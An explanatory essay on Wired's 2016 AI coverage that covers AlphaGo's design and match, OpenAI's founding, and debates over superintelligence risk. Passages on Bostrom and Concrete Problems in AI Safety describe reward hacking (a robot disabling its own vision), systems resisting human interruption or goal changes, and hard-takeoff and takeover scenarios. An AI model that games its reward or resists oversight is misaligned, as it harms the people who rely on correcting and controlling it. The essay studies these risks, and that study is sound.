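# Wired on AI in 2016: AlphaGo, OpenAI and the issue guest-edited by Barack Obama

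## Wired and the debate about AI risk at the start of 2016

In 2016 the American technology magazine Wired covered three events that introduced a wide public to modern artificial intelligence (AI). In March AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that Elon Musk and others had announced in December 2015, spent its first months hiring researchers and releasing its work. In the autumn President Barack Obama guest-edited an issue of the magazine and gave it an interview about AI. By then scientists, philosophers and businesspeople had been arguing for two years about whether very capable AI might one day endanger humanity.

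Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe launched Wired in January 1993. Its editorial office is in San Francisco, and in 2016 it belonged to the publisher Condé Nast. Its editor-in-chief, Scott Dadich, had a background in design. He had been the magazine's creative director from 2006 to 2010, according to TheWrap's *Scott Dadich Named Top Editor at Wired*. He led Wired from 2012 until early 2017, when he left to start a design and strategy firm. On leaving, he wrote on Instagram that journalism meant "watching from the sidelines", according to MediaPost's *Thompson Returns To 'Wired' As EIC*.

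Cade Metz, a senior staff writer, reported on both AlphaGo and OpenAI. He had studied English at Duke, with some programming on the side, and had been US editor of the British technology site The Register. In Duke University's profile *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent* (2021), he complained that journalists write too little about engineers. His Wired feature on Google's attempt to master Go was a cover story, according to his publisher, Penguin. The New York Times hired him in 2017 and said in its announcement, which Talking Biz News reprinted, that he had spent six years at Wired covering AI and other new technologies. This account relies on independent reports of Wired's articles, not the articles themselves.

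### Bill Joy's essay of 2000

Wired's best-known earlier article about the danger was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Bill Joy, who was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote it for the April 2000 issue. The newsletter Faster, Please! still ranks the essay among the magazine's most famous articles.

Joy worried above all about self-replication. He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might each produce things that copy themselves and escape control, without the massive research facilities that nuclear weapons required. He wanted society to give up certain technologies, under a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called the essay a landmark and the verification idea impractical. The article also expressed doubt that a robotic world was possible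 "in our lifetimes, if at all", citing the relative failure of AI.

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the Berkeley researcher Paul Duguid were surprised that Wired had published an essay as cautionary as Joy's. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they wrote that the magazine had been "a cheerleader for the digital age" for most of a decade and that few people looked to it for ways to slow innovation down.

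Brown and Duguid objected that Joy had left society out. In the 1950s futurists had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, regulators, treaties and two bad accidents then drastically slowed the industry. Brown and Duguid expected similar forces to act on Joy's technologies, and they accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. They added that robots could not learn in any significant way and that no computer came near a five-year-old's command of language. Computers have since learned to talk, but the point about social forces still holds. It is hardly a reason not to issue a warning, though, because it is a claim about what people do once someone has warned them.

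### The terms

Joy had written about robots in a broad sense. By 2016, people debating AI were using more precise terms. Most press coverage needed these terms but did not always use them.

Narrow AI, or specialised AI, is a system built for one kind of task, such as playing Go or recognising images. All AI in use in 2016 was narrow. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would be far more capable than humans in nearly every field. AI safety is the work of making AI systems do what their designers intend and of preventing serious harm from them. It covers both narrow systems and hypothetical ones such as AGI.

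Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward signal when the result is good, and shifts towards whatever earned the reward. The method is attractive because nobody has to tell the program which actions are right. But this also creates a difficulty, because the program learns to collect the reward as written, which may differ slightly from what the designer wanted.

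### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Much of the argument went back to *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, gave a careful account of it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*. Brundage (2015) wrote that Bostrom was arguing against the "null hypothesis" that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet.

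Bostrom did not offer a date. He thought human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, with some chance of its coming much sooner or much later. What might follow worried him more. Software can be copied and edited, and it can be given more memory and more processors, so he saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. He modelled the speed of the climb as a ratio:

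rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. At first, human developers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point", the system supplies most of it, so the effort increases as the system becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and one project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to be able to achieve its goals on a global scale.

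Whether that would be a disaster depends on the superintelligence's goals, and Bostrom's argument about these rested on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same things, including survival, resources and protection against having their goals altered. Together, the theses imply that a superintelligence could be dangerous without being malicious. The control problem is how to build one that does what people want. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong illustrated the difficulty with an AI told to keep humans safe and happy, which might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom examined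 the obvious remedies, including an "oracle" that only answers questions, and found most of them more dangerous than they looked. Brundage judged that Bostrom's better ideas were far from ready to use.

Brundage also reported the objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills with no single place to improve them, so he could not see how one project would outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace, using funding as the measure of effort, found surprisingly little evidence that more effort speeds up a technology. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI research might hit a wall of complexity, perhaps the same one that limits human brains.

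All three objections concern how fast and how far AI would improve. None of them solves the control problem, and Brundage thought the book's advice on design was useful even if no dominant superintelligence ever appeared.

### Musk's warnings and the complaint about the press

Most people met these ideas through Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book, as City A.M.'s *Elon Musk* reported, and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a line repeated in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. That October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He also called for international regulation in the same speech, according to *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014).

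He also paid for research, giving $10 million in January 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Fortune (2015) reported that by July, 37 research groups had shared about $7 million in grants from the programme. The institute's notice, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), lists Wired among the outlets that covered the gift. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) records that the magazine also covered an open letter that month in which leading AI researchers called for work on making AI robust and beneficial. So Wired's readers had come across the subject well before AlphaGo played Lee.

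The letter was mild, but some of the coverage made it sound alarming. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and the BBC for turning it into doomsday headlines. It also attacked journalists in general for repeatedly quoting Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher.

Bostrom's defenders, by contrast, complained that critics missed his argument. Brundage pointed to a run of opinion pieces that claimed to debunk the worry about AI risk by listing what current AI could not do. Bostrom had granted that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but held that the control problem was hard enough to justify starting work on it now. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research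 group in Berkeley, had made a similar complaint about experts and suggested that some critics of Bostrom's book had probably not read it.

The debate continued through 2016. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni objected to news coverage of long-term risk and blamed it on Bostrom's reliance on expert surveys. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Bostrom's book did not owe its influence to the surveys.

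On 19 January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI, who won 27 per cent of a public vote among ten nominees. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking and said alarmist talk would erode support for research. In the same statement (ITIF, 2016), he admitted that hardly anyone spent as much on advancing AI as Musk did.

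### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to move the discussion onto ordinary engineering ground. Public debate had dwelt on extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents, wrote Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and this could lead to speculation that lacked precision. They wrote instead about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed machine learning systems. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office, and they used it to set out five problems:

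- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: paid for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it must learn to bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, though it can only occasionally ask the people in the office.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping techniques, it must not try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
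- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two arise when the designer has written down the wrong goal, and the third when the right goal takes too many resources to check often. In the last two, the goal is right but the learning process causes the trouble.

Even keeping the robot from breaking the vase is harder than it looks. A designer could penalise the robot for any difference between the room's present and initial states, but then the robot would try to stop everyone else from changing anything too. It is better to compare the room with how it would have been had the robot stood still, but standing still is not always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Both methods also depend on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can be described as either constant or always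 changing.

Amodei and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning, more complex environments and greater autonomy would make such failures matter more. None of the problems on their list requires a superintelligence, but reward hacking is a small-scale version of the heroin drip, and a reader of Bostrom would have recognised it.

### What experts told the White House

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI. It also asked the public for information before publishing a report in October. MIRI later published extracts from the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. It chose passages on safety and long-term outcomes, so the collection shows the range of opinions well but not how common each one was.

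Bostrom's own submission was technical. He proposed four research topics that he called "shovel ready". Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, also appear in *Concrete Problems*. The third, interruptibility, is about how to keep a learning system from resisting a human who steps in to stop it. The fourth, value learning, is about how a machine might infer what people want when they do not say so and are not perfectly rational. Bostrom's research priorities were close to the industry's. Google and its sister company X both endorsed the *Concrete Problems* list, and Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public money so that work on aligning AI with its users' values could start early.

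Others rejected the premise. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient, which is the version of the risk shown in films. Nate Soares of MIRI, answering the same request, said that the worry had nothing to do with emergent consciousness and was that a system might pursue its programmed goals too well when those goals might be wrong. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a libertarian-leaning think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs, and offered OpenAI as evidence that private companies were already thinking ahead. Soares and Hagemann agreed that government should not hold the technology back. Soares also advised against broad regulation, which put him at odds with Musk.

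The two scientific societies in the collection had more authority. Sven Koenig, writing for the special interest group on AI of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), said that the media favoured spectacular successes and failures, science fiction and the opinions of "celebrity non-experts", and that parts of the public had come to fear superhuman machines as a result. He said most experts thought such machines were decades away and perhaps impossible. He was equally worried that exaggerated optimism could lead people to use AI where it would fail.

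Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), said that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and he too blamed the popular media for amplifying prominent people from other fields. But he also called safety research urgent and wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He asked whether government should limit the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them.

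A 2016 survey makes it hard to read Smith's claim about most researchers as a dismissal of the whole subject by the field. AI researchers were given a version of the argument for risk by Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who shared many of Bostrom's concerns, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, 11 per cent said the problem was not real, 19 per cent said it was not important, and the other 70 per cent thought it at least moderately important. A researcher can doubt that superintelligence is coming soon and still think the problem worth studying, and Bostrom held roughly that view on timing.

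Smith also complained that the victories of AlphaGo and IBM's quiz-playing Watson on narrowly structured problems had given people the false impression that AI now had general, human-level intelligence.

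## Cade Metz's reporting on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo could only play Go, which made it narrow AI in the strictest sense. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The rules are simple and both players can see the whole board. Yet in early 2015, almost eighteen years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, the best Go programs still played only as well as strong amateurs.

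### Why Go was hard for computers

In principle a computer could solve any game of this kind by following every line of play to its end. The number of lines is roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the number of moves in a game. In chess b is about 35 and d about 80, which gives around 10^123 lines. In Go b is about 250 and d about 150, which gives around 10^360. The observable universe contains an estimated 10^80 atoms, according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) by Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell.

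Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then score the position. That works because the pieces still on the board are a fair guide to who is winning. In Go all the stones are alike, and a stone's worth depends on what surrounds it and on fights that may come a hundred moves later.

DeepMind published its solution in *Nature* in January 2016. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that researchers had believed scoring Go positions was intractable. DeepMind used neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, to shrink the search. One kind proposed a few plausible moves, so the search could ignore most of the 250 possible moves. Another scored positions, so the search did not have to continue to the end of the game.

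### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human players, using about 30 million positions from games that strong amateurs had played online on the KGS Go Server. The team adjusted the network until it gave high probabilities to the moves those players had chosen. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. The team also trained a cruder network that was right only 24 per cent of the time but ran about 1,500 times as fast.

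The next stage was reinforcement learning. A copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for anything that happened along the way. The training algorithm then changed the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by this rule:

change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(a | s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to move a in position s, and z is the final reward. After a win, every move the network made becomes more likely, and after a loss every move becomes less likely. The rule also penalises good moves in lost games, but over more than a million games the good moves appear more often in wins. The improved network beat the imitation network in more than 80 per cent of their games. It also won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, an open-source program that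 ran 100,000 simulations per move, even though the network did not look ahead.

The third step was to train a network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share one outcome. Its error was 0.19 on the games it was trained on and 0.37 on new ones. So they had the self-play network play 30 million more games against itself and trained on only one position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

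During a game, AlphaGo put these parts together in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had used since the 2000s. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree of possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u ∝ P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, P is the probability that the imitation network gives the move, and N is the number of earlier visits. At first, the search therefore favors moves that humans would be likely to play. As a move collects visits, its bonus u shrinks, and the search turns to moves that have done well or that it has hardly tried. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it with the value network, scores it again by having the fast network play the game out, and averages the two scores. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays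 the move with the most visits.

The imitation network worked better in this search than the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap, which experts had thought was at least a decade away.

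### The match

Fan was a much weaker player than Lee, who had won 18 international titles. Lee predicted he would win by a landslide, and Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian specialist in game-playing AI, also expected him to win. Lee and AlphaGo played five games at a hotel in Seoul for a prize of one million dollars.

| Game | Date (2016) | Lee's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Black | AlphaGo | 186 |
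| 2 | 10 March | White | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Black | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | White | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Black | AlphaGo | 280 |

In game one Lee seemed to be in control until AlphaGo took the lead in the last 20 minutes. He said afterwards that he had made a serious error early on, and that AlphaGo had made a move no human would have played.

The most famous move of the match was move 37 of game two, when AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually make that kind of move closer to the edge. Commentators at first took it for a mistake, and Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply. DeepMind's engineers looked up the probability that a human would have played there, which was about 1 in 10,000.

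That figure came from the imitation network, as Dean explains, and the search formula shows how AlphaGo could still choose the move. Suppose the network gives an obvious move a probability of 20 per cent and move 37 a probability of 0.01 per cent. After about 2,000 visits to the obvious move, its bonus has fallen to that of the untried move 37. If the two moves otherwise look equally good, the search then tries move 37. If those simulations go well, the move's Q rises and the search visits it more often.

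It is less clear how much the move contributed to the win. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, calls it decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. An Younggil, a professional player who analysed the game at the time, admired the move but called Lee's answer "exquisite" and judged that the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee said he had never felt ahead.

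In game three Lee attacked hard, but AlphaGo defended without trouble and clinched the match. An and his fellow analyst David Ormerod concluded that the program was stronger than any known human player.

Lee won game four. He took territory at the edges, let AlphaGo build influence in the centre and then staked the game on breaking into it. Commentators had begun to expect him to lose when, on move 78, he wedged a stone into the middle of the board. The Chinese professional Gu Li, who had not expected the move, called it a "divine move". AlphaGo answered badly while still estimating its chance of winning at 70 per cent. Eight moves later the estimate collapsed, and AlphaGo played a run of very poor moves. Ormerod suspected that the tree search was at fault, because it spends little time on lines that look unpromising and can miss one in which a single unlikely move changes the game.

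Lee asked to play black in game five, which he considered the harder colour to win with against AlphaGo. The program made what Hassabis called a "bad mistake" early on, but recovered and won a close game.

### What Wired reported

Over 200 million people watched the match, according to Google DeepMind. Many were in East Asia. About 60 million watched Chinese-language coverage of game one, while the main English-language stream averaged about 80,000 viewers. Most English speakers who followed the match must have done so through reporters such as Metz.

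According to later accounts, Wired reported that Fan Hui's world ranking had risen from 633 to around 300 by March 2016, after his games against AlphaGo. Fan said the program had made him a better player. One player's ranking over a few months is weak evidence of that, but professionals did start studying seriously with Go programs from 2017.

Wired also quoted one of AlphaGo's creators, who said that although the team had programmed the machine to play, "we have no idea what moves it will come up with". He said the moves emerged from the training and were "out of our hands".

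Another report explained why AlphaGo sometimes played moves that seemed to give up points needlessly. The program maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin. Offered an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points or a 99 per cent chance of winning by 1.5, it would take the second, because its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The expected reward was 0.60 for the first option and 0.98 for the second. If the reward had instead been the winning margin, with nothing for a loss, the first option would have been worth 16 and the second about 1.5. In game two, commentators thought AlphaGo's move 167 was a blunder that gave Lee a chance. An suggested that such a slack move might be better read as "a declaration of victory".

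After game three, anyone could have predicted that AlphaGo would probably win the next game, but nobody could have said how. This matters to AI safety because designers who cannot predict what a system will do cannot approve its actions in advance, and have to rely on its objective being the right one. In Go this is harmless, because the worst the program can do is play a bad move.

The margin shows how a system can sacrifice anything its objective leaves out. AlphaGo gave up points freely because its objective counted only the win. That was not a problem, since DeepMind wanted only a win. But the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* breaks the vase for the same reason, because its reward does not include the vase. Game four also shows the risk of relying on a system's own estimates, since an operator watching AlphaGo's 70 per cent estimate would have seen no cause for alarm.

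None of the passages that later accounts quote or cite from Wired makes this connection, but they are a small part of the magazine's coverage of the match, so Metz may have made it elsewhere. The longest passage, on understanding, comes from a feature about what AlphaGo could teach people about being human. Metz wrote that with move 37 the program "proved it understands, or at least appears to mimic understanding". He said it had shown what Go players might call intuition, and that it was not "cranking through a brute-force predictive algorithm".

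The technology writer Gil Press objected to this passage in *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018). He compared it to a 1997 essay in which the columnist Charles Krauthammer marvelled that Deep Blue played "Creatively. Humanly." AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, and Press saw its play as brute force like Deep Blue's, with statistics added. He suggested that the astonishing moves of both machines might have been bugs.

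Press was right that AlphaGo depended on heavy computation, and Metz contrasted it too sharply with brute force, since the program did search. But a network that beats Pachi without looking ahead has learned something about Go that speed alone does not provide. Move 37 is also unlikely to have been a bug, since the ordinary working of the search can explain it. Dean's description seems the fairest. She agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program", in the sense that it combined known methods on a very large scale with careful engineering.

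### How the press framed AlphaGo

Metz's interest in what people could learn from the machine was typical of public accounts of the match. Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, compared stories about Deep Blue and AlphaGo in newspapers, specialised magazines, biographies, the live broadcasts and the main documentaries. In 1997 IBM and the broadcasters presented a struggle between humanity and an obscure, humanlike machine, whereas in 2016 DeepMind and the media presented a fruitful collaboration with an AI that was transparent and unlike a human. Bory argues that companies use such stories to promote their products, and that talk of beauty and trust can affect how readily people accept AI in everyday life.

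His study is interpretive and does not measure how common each story was. Still, some of the Wired material fits it well. Fan's climb up the rankings is a story of cooperation, and so is the headline of another Metz article, in which AlphaGo and Lee together redefined the future "in two moves". The creator's remark fits badly, because a program is hardly transparent if its own makers cannot say what it will do next.

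Chinese news media were also more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as non-threatening, which may reflect cultural differences and what Go means in each country. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI news more generally, with North American articles 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral. Much of that gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for the more negative tone of North American news, which may also explain some of the American unease about AlphaGo.

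Press coverage was calm, but the investor and AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee has called the match China's "Sputnik moment" and argues that it led the country to put billions of dollars into AI, according to the Computer History Museum. On this account, the American lead alarmed people.

### What came after

In 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie by three games to nil. That October DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, starting from random play and improving only by playing itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that it beat the earlier, champion-defeating AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. The 30 million human moves turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and MuZero extended it to Atari video games without being given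 the rules.

Lee retired in 2019. The South Korean news agency Yonhap gave the reason as "Unable to win over AI Go players" in the headline of its interview with him. The essayist Gwern Branwen lists the interview in his *'AlphaGo' directory*.

Human players have not caught up with Go programs since. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a series against KataGo by two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap in each game. In the deciding game this put him 18.5 points ahead at the start, with an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning, according to Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026, in Chinese). Most people in the Go world had still expected him to lose. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) does not mention the handicap.

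Lee now teaches at a university in Ulsan. In a lecture for the match's tenth anniversary, he said that AI had widened the gap between the top Go players and the rest, because the best players make better use of it (Seoul Shinmun, *Lee Sedol, Ten Years After the AlphaGo Match*, 2026, in Korean). In August he told a conference that he too had lost his job to AI and that there was no need to panic (Yeon, *"I Too Lost My Job to AI"*, 2026, in Korean).

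Hassabis writes that the match changed Go, heralded the modern era of AI and showed that DeepMind's techniques were ready for scientific problems. The results he lists include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize, and AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms. Dean counts AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, as a descendant of AlphaGo, along with systems for designing chips and speeding up sorting. But she thinks AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve share little with AlphaGo except the name. The two accounts are compatible if AlphaGo gave DeepMind the confidence to attempt protein folding but not the method.

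They also differ on how significant move 37 was. At a reunion with Lee in Seoul in April, Hassabis called it the "most incredible moment" of the match and a sign that AI can be creative, The Korea Times reported in *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). In an essay a month earlier, however, he wrote that true invention would mean devising a game as deep and elegant as Go, and that AlphaGo had only found a new way to play one.

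## OpenAI's first months and the argument for openness

OpenAI's founders wanted somebody other than Google, DeepMind's owner, to build general AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

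### The launch

The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher, became research director. Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company with no need to make money for investors. It promised to share its patents with the world and to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code.

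OpenAI also wrote that its donors had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The donors included Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon Web Services. Brockman and Altman had originally planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever the others did not give.

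The non-profit received far less than the $1 billion pledged. OpenAI (2024) wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that it had raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors. Tax filings show it had received $133 million by 2021, about 13 per cent of the pledge. Reporters who repeated the $1 billion figure in December 2015 could not have known how Musk had arrived at it.

### What Metz reported

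Wired published Metz's article on OpenAI in April 2016, and later accounts rely on it for how the laboratory hired its staff. Brockman met Yoshua Bengio and drew up a list of the best AI researchers. Nine of them joined in December as OpenAI's first employees. (The launch announcement also names nine staff but includes Brockman, so the two counts differ slightly.) Wojciech Zaremba, one of the nine, said he had turned down "borderline crazy" offers of two to three times his market value. A Google employee said he was willing to move partly because of the people and very largely because of the mission. Metz also covered the safety motive, since later accounts cite the article for Musk's concern about existential risk from AI.

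The emails support the story about pay. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI had first offered its founding team $175,000 each, plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the team huge counteroffers. OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 the next day and asked them to promise to ignore other bids.

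Zaremba and his colleagues gave up money for the mission, but their employers believed they were in a race. About two weeks before AlphaGo played Lee, Musk wrote that without the best people in the world "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

OpenAI's first well-known product was OpenAI Gym, a research tool it released as a public beta in April 2016. Gym is a collection of tasks for reinforcement learning, such as balancing a pole on a cart or playing an Atari game. All the tasks use the same format for actions and rewards, so researchers could compare different methods on identical tasks. In December OpenAI released Universe, which did something similar for a much wider range of games, websites and other applications.

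### The founders' argument

Giving away a set of practice tasks is plainly useful and hardly dangerous. The founders, however, intended to share far more than that, and they gave safety as a reason. Altman and Musk made the case to the journalist Steven Levy at the time of the launch. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will eventually build AI that surpasses human intelligence.
2. If one company or person has the only such system, nobody can counteract it when it goes wrong or when its owner abuses it.
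3. Most people are good, so if many people have AIs of similar power, they can together contain the few who mean harm.
4. It is therefore safest to spread powerful AI as widely as possible, and OpenAI can do so by giving its work away.

Levy asked whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil". Musk said that the founders had debated the question quite a bit, and Altman answered with the third step of the argument. He also went well beyond the announcement's "strongly encouraged" when he promised, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone."

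The announcement may at first have been more cautious. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it the same day for the Future of Life Institute, with OpenAI wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In the version now on OpenAI's website, that phrase ends "as possible". A blogger who quoted it six days after the launch also left out "safely", so if OpenAI did drop the word, it probably did so early.

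The argument is that AI, much like political power in the liberal view, is safest when many people hold some of it. This is true only if owners can control their AIs, no AI gets far ahead of the rest, and defenders can keep up with attackers.

### "Should AI Be Open?"

The blogger was Scott Alexander, and his Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) became the best-known reply. It opens with a fable set in the 1920s, in which a group of thinkers fears that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household, even though a small mistake in building it would blow up the hemisphere.

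Alexander thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil missed the main danger. He wrote that people had no right to expect that anybody could control the first superintelligence. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother. Dr. Amoral works faster, so Dr. Good can win only by starting with better ideas or better colleagues. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace.

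Alexander granted that openness made most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond any human in about a month. He pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. If AI took a similar course, there would be no period in which many people owned AIs of similar strength.

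Alexander also asked what the founders were afraid of. A government can regulate or break up a company that grows too powerful if it notices in time. An AI could help its owner overpower the government only if it improved too fast for anyone to respond. In that case, publishing the research would give Dr. Evil the same power. This is the best part of the essay, because the founders' argument needed AI to be powerful enough to make a monopoly terrifying but to improve slowly enough for everyone else to keep up. Alexander was less persuasive when he played down the prospect of Google taking over the world, since readers who consider a permanent corporate dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction will weigh the risks differently.

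Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who did not speak for OpenAI, defended openness against Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He hoped to create overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects.

### Bostrom's analysis

Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* had shaped both sides of this debate, published the first detailed academic treatment of it, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He separated the control problem from what he called the political problem, how to get the people who control advanced AI to use it for the common good. The founders had mostly addressed the political problem and Alexander the control problem.

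Bostrom considered almost any kind of openness desirable in the short term. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so sharing them gets existing techniques into use sooner. He expected the effect to be small because Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published much of their research, which also made OpenAI less unusual in this respect than its name suggested. Publishing also helps a laboratory hire, since researchers want to build reputations, and Bostrom noted that this gives it a reason other than altruism to be open.

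He worried about the long-term effects of sharing science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so the race between them becomes closer. Suppose an otherwise finished AI needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a week's lead would lose it. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes an AI a hundred times slower. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

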